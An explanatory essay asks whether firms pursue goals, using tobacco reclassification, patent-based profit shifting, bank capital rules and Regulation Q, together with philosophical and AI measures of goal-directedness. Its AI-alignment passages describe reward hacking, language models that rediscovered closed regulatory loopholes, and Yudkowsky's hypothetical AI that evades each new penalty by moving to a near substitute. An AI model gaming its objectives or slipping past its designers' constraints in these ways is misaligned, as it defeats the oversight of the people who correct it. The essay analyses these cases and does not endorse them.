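# Do firms pursue goals? Evidence from tax avoidance and regulatory arbitrage

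## How firms avoid taxes and rules, and why it might show that they have goals

Tax avoidance means legally arranging one's affairs to pay less tax. In the related practice of regulatory arbitrage, a firm changes the legal form, location or label of an activity so that a lighter rule applies, while the economic substance stays much the same. Companies do both on a large scale, and when a government closes one route they often find another.

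Puff Bar, an American brand of disposable e-cigarette, is a small example. In a warning letter, *Cool Clouds Distribution, Inc. d/b/a Puff Bar* (2020), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates tobacco products, objected that the company was selling new tobacco products without the required authorization. The following February the brand came back with what its owners called a "tobacco-free nicotine" formula. This nicotine is made without tobacco leaf, and the FDA's powers covered tobacco, so the owners considered the new product outside the rules. One of them, Beltran, told CBS News that it "ended up being the better alternative". The House Oversight Committee (2021), in a letter to the FDA, was not sure that sales had ever stopped. Congress then changed the law so that the FDA could also regulate synthetic nicotine from 14 April 2022, as Perrone (2022) reported in *E-cigs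 using synthetic nicotine come under FDA oversight*.

A system is goal-directed, in the sense that matters here, if it changes its behaviour to keep bringing about some outcome when circumstances change. A new rule can serve as a perturbation test of this, because it blocks a firm's usual route to an outcome and lets an observer see whether the firm finds another. Puff Bar seems to pass, since it kept selling flavoured nicotine. But a congressman who had pursued the company complained that "two 27-year-olds" were outwitting the FDA, and those two people's goals could explain everything the company did without giving the firm a goal of its own. It is harder to explain a multinational's behaviour this way, since a multinational has a tax department, outside advisers, a board and thousands of shareholders, and perhaps none of them sees the whole plan.

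Sales can shift away from the products a rule targets even if no firm changes its behaviour. Early in 2020 the FDA announced that it would concentrate enforcement on certain flavours of prefilled cartridge for reusable e-cigarettes. Sales of disposables then rose notably, according to *Tobacco Taxes* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, the audit body of the US Congress. Shoppers switching to disposables that were already on sale could produce that pattern, so total sales alone do not show whether firms or customers responded to the rule.

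### The letter and the spirit

Tax evasion is saving tax unlawfully, for example by hiding income or inventing expenses. The line between avoidance and evasion is sharp in principle, but a court may not decide which side a case falls on until years later. Britain's tax authority, HMRC, uses "avoidance" in a narrower sense. In its *Tax gaps* (2025), the word covers only arrangements, often contrived, that seek an advantage Parliament never intended and stay "within the letter, but not the spirit, of the law". A company that buys a machine and claims the allowance Parliament created for machines has lawfully cut its tax, but HMRC would not call that avoidance. The broad sense is more useful for studying firms because it does not require judging what Parliament intended.

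The letter of a rule is what its words require, and its spirit is the purpose lawmakers had in writing it. The OECD (2023), an organisation of mostly rich countries, asks multinationals in its guidelines to respect both, and explains that following the spirit of a tax law means "discerning and following the intention of the legislature". It adds that no company has to pay more than the law requires under that interpretation.

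Intention can be hard to discern, as American tobacco taxes show. In 2009 Congress raised the federal tax on roll-your-own tobacco to match the tax on cigarettes, but left the tax on pipe tobacco well below it. The tax code separates the two by appearance, type, packaging and labelling, with no physical test, so a manufacturer could relabel much the same tobacco as pipe tobacco. One expert told GAO that the change of labels seemed to happen "overnight". GAO's *Tobacco Taxes* (2012) reports that monthly sales of pipe tobacco rose from about 240,000 pounds in January 2009 to over 3 million in September 2011, while those of roll-your-own fell from about 2 million pounds to 315,000. Sales also shifted from small cigars to large ones. The code counts a cigar as large if a thousand of them weigh more than three pounds, and a manufacturer can modestly change the weight, as a GAO official explained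 in a podcast.

Combined sales of the two kinds of loose tobacco rose by about half between those two months. Relabelling alone cannot raise the total, so either new buyers arrived or existing ones bought more. GAO describes price-sensitive smokers as switching along with the manufacturers.

These practices went against the spirit of the law if Congress wanted to tax everything that people smoke like a cigarette at one rate. But Congress itself chose the lower rate for pipe tobacco. GAO suggested in 2012 that it consider equalizing the rates, and as of July 2025 it had not done so. A manufacturer could understandably take that inaction as approval.

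*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025), a study of how firms may respond to the European Union's AI Act, uses an older word, "avoision", for conduct in this grey zone. The conduct must comply with the letter of the law, run against its intent, and be economically rational for the firm. The last condition builds the profit motive into the definition. That is sensible for a paper meant to warn regulators, but anyone asking whether firms have goals cannot assume that motive.

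### Shifting profit with a patent

A firm's effective tax rate is the tax it pays divided by its pre-tax profit, which may differ from the rate set by law. A tax haven is a jurisdiction where foreign firms can book profit and pay very little tax on it. Profit shifting means booking profit in a low-tax country when the activity that earned it took place elsewhere.

A hypothetical group makes and sells a medical device in a country with a 25% tax rate. It has sales of €1,000 million and costs of €900 million, so it pays €25 million in tax on its profit of €100 million.

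1. The group sets up a subsidiary in a country with no corporate tax and transfers the patent on the device to it.
2. The subsidiary licenses the patent back to the company that makes the device, for a royalty of €80 million a year.
3. The manufacturing company deducts the royalty as a business cost. Its taxable profit drops to €20 million and its tax to €5 million.
4. The subsidiary books the €80 million as profit and pays nothing on it.

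The group still earns €100 million before tax, because a payment between its own companies cancels out. Its tax has fallen by €20 million, the royalty multiplied by the 25-point difference in rates, even though the factory, staff and device have not moved.

The example leaves out any tax on the transfer of the patent or on the royalty as it crosses the border, and both can matter. It also leaves out the global minimum tax, a 15% floor that many countries began to apply in 2024. If the floor applies in full to the subsidiary's profit, another €12 million falls due:

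| € million | Patent at home | Patent in the zero-tax country | The same, with a 15% minimum tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit in the 25% country | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Profit in the zero-tax country | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Total tax | 25 | 5 | 17 |
| Group's effective tax rate | 25% | 5% | 17% |

The global minimum tax covers only multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million in two of the last four years. In *A Global Minimum Tax for Large Firms Only*, Haufler and Kato (2024) calculate that this leaves out about 70% of multinationals, though these earn only about a tenth of the profits. Countries also agreed in 2026 to exempt groups with American headquarters from parts of the tax.

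The arm's length principle is supposed to stop a group from setting the royalty at whatever level it likes, by requiring related companies to charge each other what they would charge a stranger. This is easy enough to check for a shipload of copper, but a patent that no stranger has ever licensed has no market price to compare with, and tax agencies have few people to dispute the royalty. A group can also shift profits by having its high-tax companies overpay a low-tax affiliate for goods, or borrow from one and deduct the interest. The "Double Irish", which American technology groups made famous, was a more elaborate version of the royalty method.

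Gidron, Wier and Zucman estimate in *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023* that multinationals shifted $1,038 billion in profit to tax havens in 2023, or 34% of the profit companies booked outside their home countries. They estimate that the lost tax equalled 7.6% of global corporate tax revenue.

Shifted profit can't be observed directly, so Gidron and colleagues estimate it by comparing profits with wages. Foreign-owned firms in Ireland reported profits of nearly seven times their wage bill in 2023, whereas local Irish firms earned about half of theirs in 2015, the year of the original comparison. The estimate assumes that without shifting, foreign firms in a haven would have the same ratio as local ones, and it treats the excess as shifted. Some of the excess could in principle come from firms that really are more profitable, though earlier work by two of the three researchers found that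 differences in capital, industry and research spending do not explain it. *Profit Shifting of Multinational Corporations Worldwide* (2022) uses the country-by-country reports that large groups file and puts shifted profit at over $850 billion for 2017, compared with $732 billion in Gidron and colleagues. Differences of that size are normal in this field.

Estimates of tax avoidance depend heavily on whether the term is used narrowly or broadly. Gidron and colleagues estimate that profit shifting cost the United Kingdom 23% of its corporate tax revenue in 2023. HMRC puts the corporation tax lost to avoidance in 2023 to 2024 at about £0.3 billion, a tiny fraction of that. Some of the difference may be error, but most of it arises because the two estimates measure different things. HMRC counts only tax that was due under the law as it stood, so it leaves out tax saved through royalty payments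 that survive inspection.

### Bank capital and product classes

Banks face a rule with the same kind of gap. A bank's capital is roughly the money its shareholders have at stake, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Regulators require a minimum amount of capital that depends on the riskiness of the bank's assets. They assign each asset a weight based on its risk, and the bank's risk-weighted assets are the sum of each asset's value multiplied by its weight. Required capital is a percentage of that sum.

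Suppose a bank must hold capital equal to 8% of its risk-weighted assets, and it makes two loans of €100 million each. One goes to a company and carries a weight of 100%, so it needs €8 million of capital. The other carries a weight of 20%, so it counts as only €20 million of risk-weighted assets and needs €1.6 million. At the lower weight, €8 million of capital would support €500 million of lending. Since shareholders' money is usually more expensive than other funding, the bank has a reason to prefer assets with low weights.

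The bank can act on that preference in two ways. It can stop lending to shaky companies and lend to safe borrowers instead. This is a real response, meaning a change in what the firm does, and probably the one the regulator hoped for. Or it can keep the same exposure to the same borrowers and restructure the paperwork until the 20% weight applies, which is only relabelling. The reported ratio improves by the same amount either way, so someone who sees only that ratio can't tell which the bank did.

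In product reclassification, the equivalent for goods, a firm changes a product's label, or a feature that determines its legal category, so that the product falls into a class with a lower tax or a looser standard. The pipe tobacco needed only a new label, while the cigar had to be made slightly heavier.

### Why anyone should care

Economists usually model a company as if it maximized profit, though real companies consist of people with careers, grudges and limited attention. The simple model is useful if firms reliably recover what they lose to a rule, but it needs revising if they miss easy savings.

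Regulators have a more practical reason to care. If a government closes one avoidance channel and firms move the money to another, it won't collect all the tax it was losing through the first. Koch, Rehrl and Spengel, in *More Is Not Always Better*, judge that the European Union's anti-avoidance rules since 2015 shrank particular channels, but that the extra revenue looks small beside the added complexity and compliance costs. Yew and colleagues have a similar worry about AI regulation. They suggest, for instance, that a developer might add a token human reviewer to an automated system and then argue that the system is no longer autonomous enough for the AI Act to cover it. They offer this as a prediction, since they had few documented cases.

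Some AI researchers use companies as a familiar example of what a capable optimizer does with imperfect rules. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) likens the work of a corporation's tax lawyers to reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its designers measured success. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) give a concrete example in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They trained language models in simulated regulatory settings, and the models rediscovered loopholes that real authorities had since closed, without being told to look for them. How much we can learn about such systems from companies depends on how reliably companies find new loopholes, and on whether the companies themselves or their hired advisers find them.

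## What would count as a test of goal-directedness

To claim that companies reliably find new loopholes is to claim something about what they would do if the old ones were closed. William James (1918) used obstacles to detect purpose in *The Principles of Psychology*, first published in 1890. Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they stay pressed against the card even though they could reach the metal by going around the edge. Romeo also moves straight towards Juliet, but if a wall stands in his way, he climbs it. James wrote that "with the lover it is the end which is fixed", whereas the filings follow a fixed path that reaches the magnet only by luck.

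When nothing is in the way, an observer can't tell whether something is moving like Romeo towards Juliet or like iron filings towards a magnet. Similarly, a firm that pays little tax when it has an easy way to do so may be pursuing low tax, or it may have set up in a low-tax country for some other reason.

James treated the pursuit of ends by a choice of means as the mark of mind, but he also reported a difficult case for this test. If an experimenter puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. After the experimenter amputates that foot, the frog often uses the left one. Pflüger and Lewes had argued that a mere mechanism would have kept moving the stump (which does sometimes happen), so the wiping must have had a purpose. James left open whether they were right. Either way, an animal without a brain can pass the test, so passing it doesn't show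 conscious planning. This makes the test easier to apply to companies, because we don't first have to settle whether a company has a mind. A tax department might reroute a payment without the board's knowledge, much as the frog's spinal cord moves the other leg without a brain.

### Feedback, and the marble in the bowl

The founders of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, used the concept of purpose without treating it as a sign of mind. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They admitted that this definition was vague and relied on examples. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its own behaviour isn't purposeful because its hands don't move towards a final state. A target-seeking torpedo's behaviour is purposeful because it steers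 by negative feedback, using the gap between its position and the target to control its next movement. A company works in a similar way if it sets a target for its effective tax rate, measures the gap each quarter and adjusts its internal prices. Missing a target doesn't prove that there was none, because a feedback system with too little damping can overshoot and overcorrect in wider and wider swings until it misses.

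Two criteria for goal-directedness, plasticity and persistence, come from a tradition that included the philosophers Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996). Kodaj (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, credits the concept of plasticity to a 1947 paper by Braithwaite. In Nagel's version, a system is plastic if it can reach its goal by different paths or from different starting points, and persistent if it adjusts to disturbances that would otherwise keep it from the goal. The standard example is a mammal's blood, which stays about 90% water. After the animal drinks, its kidneys remove more water, and after it sweats, its muscles release some into the blood.

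A marble in a bowl also meets both criteria, since it reaches the bottom from any side and returns there after a push. To exclude such cases, Nagel added the condition, roughly, that the variables governing the system must be independent of one another. Mark Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, tries several readings of this condition and finds a counterexample to each. A pendulum hung from a rubber band whose length changes with temperature has two independent variables, and a steel pendulum with a magnet under it has two independent restoring forces. Nagel later required that the system's own structure, and not just the laws of nature, produce the balance between disturbance and correction. Bedau answers that the marble's balance depends on structure too, because smashing the bowl stops the marble from returning. He concludes that the mistake was trying to define goals without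 reference to value.

A firm's financial ratios can return to their old level after a disturbance without the firm pursuing a goal. Suppose a regulator raises the risk weight on a type of loan that a bank no longer makes. The bank's reported capital ratio drops, then climbs back as borrowers repay, without anyone at the bank doing anything. A useful test of goal-directedness has to subtract this kind of recovery.

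An observer can also name the wrong goal. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, discusses plankton that move up and down during the day, which keeps the light around them roughly constant. An experimenter with lamps can show that they respond to light, but they probably benefit from something that goes along with light, such as safety from predators. A company might likewise steer by the tax rate in its annual report, because investors look at it, while its owners benefit from the cash saved on tax. To find out which of the two the company follows, an observer needs a rule that changes only one of them.

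### Formal versions

Explicitly cybernetic accounts fell out of favour in the philosophy of biology, but AI researchers have returned to the idea because they want to detect goals in machines. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions affected the world differently. One of its examples is a firm that sets a price to maximize profit. The firm would probably set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider.

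They turn this into an experiment with a mouse on the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time, and there is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right. The experimenter cuts that chance to 10% and lets the mouse learn this. If the mouse now heads left, its decision rule depends on where the cheese is likely to be, and the experimenter can infer that the mouse is a decision-maker whose objective is the cheese.

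A new tax law is a similar intervention, since it changes the consequences of a given arrangement. Like the mouse, the firm must learn about the change for this to be a test. Kenton and colleagues distinguish interventions made before a system chooses its policy from those made afterwards, when it can no longer adapt. If a government announces a levy on last year's profits, a firm can't rearrange last year's affairs, so paying the levy doesn't count as failing the test.

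Their definition sorts systems into agents and non-agents, whereas *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of degree. This measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. For example, if a mouse choosing between left and right goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, one can predict its choices better by supposing that it is pursuing the cheese than by guessing.

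1. A random guess gives each direction a probability of one half. Scoring predictions by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, this guess averages log(0.5), or −0.69.
2. The best prediction based on the goal is that the mouse goes for the cheese with a probability of 0.8 and otherwise errs. It averages 0.8 × log(0.8) + 0.2 × log(0.2), or −0.50.
3. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that never errs scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores zero.

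"Maximum entropy" means that the researchers build the goal-based prediction from the most random behaviour that would reach a given level of success, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal. A system that cannot affect an outcome always scores zero for it, so a firm's score does not rise if its tax bill falls only because the government cut the rate. The measure also ignores direction, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it.

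Neither approach separates a system that doesn't try from one that tries and lacks the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, deal with this by comparing what a system achieves with what it could have achieved:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

Here R is the system's average score on a task, R₀ is the average score from acting at random, and R* is the average score it would get by making full use of its abilities. A value of 1 means full use, 0 means no better than chance, and anything above 1 means the researchers underestimated its abilities. To estimate R*, they tested the parts of a task separately. For example, when the task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, they first had the model estimate the height of a single block, then simulated how good its towers would be if it always measured that well.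 A system that measures poorly can therefore still score 1 if it makes full use of the abilities it has.

Nobody can break a multinational down like that. Researchers don't know its best available tax plan, and its own tax department probably doesn't either, so R* can't be calculated. Random action is also a poor baseline, because no company arranges its affairs at random.

### Who draws the boundary?

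Before using any of these measures, someone has to decide what the system is and what its goal might be. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that whether a system has agency, meaning the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, always depends on such choices. They call these choices a reference frame. It fixes where the system ends and its surroundings begin, how to tell whether the system is the source of its own actions, what makes a goal meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. They regard these choices as arbitrary. An observer can describe a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill, and a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees as having the goal of 20 degrees.

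The choice of boundary matters a great deal for companies. In the earlier example of the medical-device group, an observer who looks only at the manufacturing company sees a firm giving its money away in royalties, while one who looks at the whole group sees a tax saving. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* calls it the metonymic fallacy to credit a part with a goal that belongs only to the larger whole. One can also make the reverse mistake and credit a company with a goal that belongs only to its owner.

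Frame-dependence probably doesn't make a test impossible, because some frames predict better than others. Suppose an analyst treats the device group as seeking low tax. If a government stops the deduction for royalties, the analyst can predict that the group will try interest payments or internal prices instead, and that prediction can be wrong. Describing the rock as wanting to roll downhill adds nothing to what we can already predict from gravity. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as one possible principle for choosing a frame, an idea they trace to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, similarly want empirical tests to settle where talk of goals applies, whatever the system is made of. Frame-dependence does rule out choosing the frame after seeing the results, because an analyst who is free to pick the boundary and the outcome afterwards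 can nearly always find some combination for which the firm "recovered".

### Nearest unblocked strategy

The criteria above concern whether a system finds another route. A hypothesis from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, also predicts what that route will look like. Eliezer Yudkowsky set it out in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital. If a system judges some action X to be best and its designers penalize X, the next-best action may be X′, the action most like X that the penalty misses.

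His example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. The penalty seems to work until the AI becomes a little smarter and turns to cocaine. When they ban a list of drugs, it wants to research a new one that isn't on the list. When they ban forcing any psychoactive drug on people, it plans to build a separate machine to do it, and later to pay humans to do it. In general, the AI's preferences U₁ have a best attainable option X₁ that people find unacceptable. The programmers add a penalty P₁, which creates new preferences U₂, and the AI settles on something harmless. When its range of options grows, the best option under U₂ is X₂, which differs from X₁ just enough to escape P₁. The programmers then need P₂, and so on.

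In Yudkowsky's cycle, the trouble returns only when new options appear. For a firm, that might be when an adviser invents a new structure or a foreign parliament passes a new law. But a firm may already have a second-best plan ready, in which case it would recover almost at once. The two explanations therefore predict different delays.

The Arbital entry lists three preconditions. First, the system must select actions by their consequences, or run some other search that can find a similar action meeting the same criterion. Second, the domain must be too rich for anyone to list every action similar to X. In noughts and crosses, anyone can check that no other square is strategically almost the same as the centre, but the real world has too many possibilities. Third, the people writing the penalties must be unable to say exactly what they value. Chess doesn't meet this condition because its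 rules define a win, so a programmer doesn't have to keep patching a chess program forever.

Tax law seems to meet the last two. Companies can combine contracts, subsidiaries and countries in a great many ways, and legislators who want to tax profit "where it arises" have only rough proxies for that, such as the arm's length principle. Whether firms meet the first is an open question. If a firm responds to a ban by switching to a close substitute, that is some evidence that they do, but it may be weak evidence, as another of Yudkowsky's examples shows. He imagines an early, incompetent chess program that keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board for strange reasons. If a programmer forbids that, the program might well throw the queen onto the left edge for the same reasons. So a close substitute shows that the cause of the old behaviour remains, but that cause need not be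 the sensible pursuit of a goal.

Yudkowsky thinks law-abiding humans are poor analogies for algorithms, but he says some economic actors expect no legal or social penalty for "obeying the letter rather than the spirit of the law". When a government outlaws something lucrative, he writes, these actors very often move to a near neighbour that "barely evades the letter of the law". He gives no cases or figures. American manufacturers who relabelled roll-your-own tobacco as pipe tobacco fit the description well, but one case can't show that such moves happen very often. His condition about penalties is easier to test. If he is right, such moves should be rarer where courts look to the purpose of a law, or where customers punish companies for them.

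A commenter on the entry objected that no reasonable designer would build an AI to maximize something and then add penalties, so the problem mostly counts against that design. The objection is weaker for companies, because legislators can't redesign a company's motives and have to rely mostly on definitions and penalties.

### The share restored

For a firm that a new rule has hit, a simple yardstick is the share restored, the part of a passive firm's loss that the firm wins back by changing its behaviour:

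share restored = (outcome after adjusting − outcome if the firm stood still) / (outcome before − outcome if the firm stood still)

Suppose a company saves €100 million a year in tax through a royalty arrangement. A new law restricts the arrangement, and if the company changed nothing it would save only €20 million. Two years later it saves €76 million. It has won back €56 million of the €80 million it stood to lose, or 70%.

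The formula has the same form as the one Everitt and colleagues use, but a different floor and ceiling. The floor is what a passive firm would get. This deals with the marble problem, because the floor already includes anything that comes back without the firm changing its behaviour. The ceiling is what the firm had before, since its best possible outcome is unknown. A share of 70% may therefore mean that the firm stopped trying, or that no lawful route would have given it more. A share above 100% means the firm found something better than its old arrangement. If that option had been open all along, the firm had been passing up money.

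Nobody ever observes the passive outcome, because the firm didn't stand still. The estimate of it can move the answer a lot:

| € million a year | Before | If passive | After two years | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 100 | 20 | 76 | 70% |
| The law would have cost a passive firm less | 100 | 50 | 76 | 52% |
| The new route costs an extra €10 million a year in fees | 100 | 20 | 66 | 57.5% |
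| Profits, and so potential savings, grew by a fifth anyway | 120 | 24 | 76 | 54% |

The "before" figure also changes in the last row because the right comparison is with what the old route would have saved by then.

Tax saved may also be the wrong outcome to measure. A company that cares about profit after tax will give up a tax saving if keeping it would mean closing a factory worth more than the saving. Its share restored, measured by tax saved, would be low even though it was pursuing profit perfectly well.

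The speed of recovery matters as well as the percentage recovered. If the company saves €30 million after one year, it has restored only 12.5%, and the jump to 70% in the next year suggests that it had to search for a route or build one. Firms may also move before a law takes effect, in which case the final year before the law is the wrong baseline.

The money and effort a firm will spend on an outcome show how much that outcome matters to it. Psychologists measure human motivation in a similar way with progressive ratio tasks, in which each further reward takes more work, and record when people stop. Spending €5 million to keep €56 million a year is weak evidence of a goal, since almost any firm would do it. Closing offices or moving headquarters for a smaller sum is stronger evidence, unless the firm spends more than it saves, in which case it is either making a mistake or pursuing something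 else.

A test should also consider whether the company's way around the law is new. Switching to an arrangement that the company already uses in three other countries takes little search. Adopting a structure that nobody had used before the law passed is stronger evidence that the company was looking for another way to reach its goal.

### Other ways to get the same pattern

Even a fast, costly and inventive recovery does not prove that the firm has a goal, because at least four other things can produce such a recovery.

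Habit is the simplest alternative explanation. James pointed out that acts which begin with conscious intention, such as playing the piano, can become automatic and still look purposive. A tax department might set up a patent company in whatever country is available because it always has. Everitt and colleagues draw on psychologists' distinction between goal-directed actions, which people choose for their outcomes, and habits, which respond much less to what an outcome is worth. This suggests a test that removes the benefit of the arrangement instead of restricting it. If the home country cut its tax rate to zero, the device group's royalty would save nothing. A group that was after low tax should then stop paying lawyers to maintain the arrangement, while a group acting from habit would carry on for some time.

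An industry can also recover its tax savings without any firm changing how it arranges its taxes. If ten firms each save €10 million, the industry saves €100 million. Eight of them use a route that a new law closes completely, and the other two use one that stays lawful, so the industry's saving drops to €20 million. The two firms can now undercut the rest, win their customers and grow until each saves €38 million. The industry then saves €76 million, which is a share restored of 70%. Following the same firms over time reveals that none adapted, because the eight never recover their savings. The industry may still count as adaptive in a sense similar to one that Kenton and colleagues apply to a thermostat. A thermostat won't adjust if someone swaps the heater for a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently had they known about the swap. Kenton and colleagues therefore count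 the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent.

Sometimes the substitute comes from outside the company. A government that abolishes one tax relief may introduce another to keep employers happy. If the new relief is worth €40 million and reaches the company automatically, a passive company would have saved €60 million, and the share restored in the basic example drops from 70% to 40%. Advisers are a harder case because the company has to choose to hire them, but they may have done all the searching for a new route. Abel and colleagues retell the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which an observer can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. An accounting firm that sells the same scheme to fifty clients looks more like a separate agent than like the stick.

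A company may appear to pursue a low tax bill because people inside it are serving themselves. A finance director whose bonus depends on profit after tax has a reason to replace a lost tax saving even if the new arrangement harms the company in the long run. Researchers can distinguish the director's self-interest from a company goal in cases where the director's interests and the company's diverge, or where the company's behaviour changes when the director leaves. But if the board wrote the bonus contract to get a low tax bill, the company is also pursuing that goal through the director's self-interest.

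## Economic models of how a firm responds when a route is closed

Economic models of tax avoidance assume that firms pursue profit, so they can't show that firms have goals. But they do show how much of its losses a firm that pursues profit perfectly would recover after a route is closed, and this is often much less than the full amount.

### Kane's regulatory dialectic

Economist Edward Kane's *Good Intentions and Unintended Evil* (1977) describes a cycle in which a government imposes a control, firms and their customers find ways around it, and officials respond with a wider control. He called this a dialectic, after Hegel. Kane's slides *Loose Ends in Capital Regulation* (2011) label regulation the thesis, avoidance and lobbying the antithesis, and re-regulation the synthesis, which becomes the next thesis.

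Firms get better at avoiding a control the longer it lasts, because people find more loopholes and more people hear of them. Kane thought officials lag behind firms "both in time and in quality" because private employees outnumber them, work harder and have more at stake. Kane (1981), in *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation*, added that when conditions change quickly, avoidance comes sooner and the official response later. This difference in speed is a hypothesis in his theory, which he used to explain the history of American banking.

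That history includes his main example, the ceiling on deposit interest. From 1933, federal law banned interest on checking accounts and had the Federal Reserve cap savings rates. The cap hardly mattered at first. According to Federal Reserve History's *Interest Rate Controls (Regulation Q)* (2025), it stood at 2.5% in 1955, when Treasury bills paid about 1.75%. As market rates rose, the Federal Reserve often raised the cap. An increase in late 1965 let large commercial banks draw money away from savings banks and from savings and loan associations, which mainly financed housing, and mortgage credit became scarce in 1966. Congress responded that year by extending the cap to those institutions. Market rates rose further over the following years, and during booms they ran well above the cap.

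Banks gave depositors toasters and umbrellas, and sold them services below cost. At the end of the day, a bank would nominally sell securities to a large customer for the customer's spare balance and agree to buy them back at a price that included interest. Regulators restricted the gifts. The government also raised the minimum purchase of short-term Treasury securities, which made it harder for small savers to bypass the banks. But between 1970 and 1973, regulators removed the interest rate caps on certificates of deposit of $100,000 or more.

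Money market funds got around the remaining ceilings by pooling small savings to buy the high-interest instruments that only large investors could afford. The first one opened in 1972, according to Time's *The Savings Revolution*. The funds held $3.7 billion by December 1975 and grew about thirtyfold in less than six years, while Kane had expected them to double or triple. Volcker (1981), then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told a House subcommittee that the funds had doubled from $60 billion to $120 billion since Congress passed a banking law the year before.

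Some of that growth would probably have happened without the ceilings. Volcker pointed out that many banks and savings institutions held old loans at low fixed rates, so they couldn't have paid market rates on all their deposits anyway. It is also unclear whose goal the funds served. Savers recovered a market return, but many banks subject to the ceilings lost deposits to firms that were exempt. Kane himself wrote that markets adjust in what "resembles reflex action", which describes the market rather than any one firm in it.

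The fund companies give better evidence about individual firms. In 1980 the authorities briefly required money market funds to hold reserves, and according to Volcker the managers easily adapted by "cloning" their funds. He expected them to respond to a permanent requirement by splitting off the accounts it covered. The companies also came to benefit from the rule they were avoiding. Kane observed that their survival depended on the ceilings on banks, and worried that their lobbying would make repeal harder.

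*Technological and Regulatory Forces in the Developing Fusion of Financial-Services Competition* (Kane, 1984) states that a rule of this kind holds only if getting around it costs more than the firm would gain. Suppose a firm can provide two financial services together for 8 or separately for 10, and evading a ban on combining them costs 3. The firm would spend 3 to save 2, so it obeys. Then new technology cuts the cost of providing them together to 7 and the cost of evading the ban to 2. The firm would now spend 2 to save 3, so it evades the ban, even though the ban itself hasn't changed.

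### How much profit to shift

A bank either combines two services or doesn't, but a multinational can choose how much of its profit to shift to a tax haven. Bilicka, Devereux and Güçeri (2024), in *Tax Policy, Investment and Profit Shifting*, trace the conventional model of that choice to a 1994 paper by James Hines and Eric Rice. The model assumes that each extra dollar costs more to shift than the last, partly because a subsidiary reporting hardly any profit is more likely to attract an audit.

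In a simple version, a firm has profit P and shifts s of it to a haven. The tax gap d is the home tax rate minus the haven rate. Each dollar costs c to move by the route the firm uses, and g sets how steeply the cost rises with the share of profit shifted.

net gain = (d − c)s − gs²/(2P)

The firm keeps shifting until the next dollar would cost as much as it saves, which happens when c + gs/P = d. Rearranging gives the best amount to shift:

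s = P(d − c)/g

This can't exceed P, since a firm can't shift more profit than it has.

Suppose a firm has $100 million of profit, a tax gap of 0.20 and g = 0.25. Its cheapest route costs 2 cents per dollar, so it shifts 100 × 0.18/0.25, or $72 million, for a net gain of $6.48 million. If a government closes that route, the next cheapest costs 5 cents per dollar, so the firm shifts $60 million through it for a net gain of $4.50 million.

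The firm has restored 83% of its shifting but only 69% of its net gain. No other amount of shifting would leave it better off, so partial recovery is no evidence that a firm lacks a goal. It isn't strong evidence for one either, because a researcher who can't observe c and g can usually find values that fit whatever the firm did.

### Removing the payoff

Now suppose the government leaves the cheap route open but the tax gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.05, perhaps because the haven raises its rate. The best amount to shift drops to 100 × 0.03/0.25, or $12 million.

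| $ million | Shifted | Tax saved | Cost of shifting | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap route open, gap 0.20 | 72 | 14.40 | 7.92 | 6.48 |
| Cheap route closed, gap 0.20 | 60 | 12.00 | 7.50 | 4.50 |
| Cheap route open, gap 0.05 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.18 |

Switching to the 5-cent route no longer helps the firm, because its cost would use up the whole gap. The same is true of any undiscovered route that costs as much. A legislator who closes routes has to anticipate each one, whereas narrowing the gap makes all routes into that haven less worthwhile. The firm can still look for another haven where the gap is as wide as before, so narrowing the gap works best if it is done for all havens, which is one argument for a global minimum tax. Congress eventually did something similar with deposits in the 1980s, when it phased out the ceilings on savings rates and let banks pay what money market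 funds paid.

With the smaller gap, the firm's share restored is minus 28% when measured by tax saved but 42% when measured by net gain. If the firm kept shifting $72 million, it would save $3.60 million in tax but spend $7.92 million doing so. Cutting back to $12 million turns that $4.32 million loss into a small gain but raises the firm's tax bill by $3 million.

### When one route affects another

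In the example above, the rising cost depends on the total amount shifted, so the firm uses only its cheapest route and moves to the next when that one closes. But costs may rise separately for each route, for instance because an auditor who checks loans may never look at royalties. The firm then uses both routes from the start, shifting money through each until another dollar would cost more than it saves, and closing one gives it no reason to use the other more.

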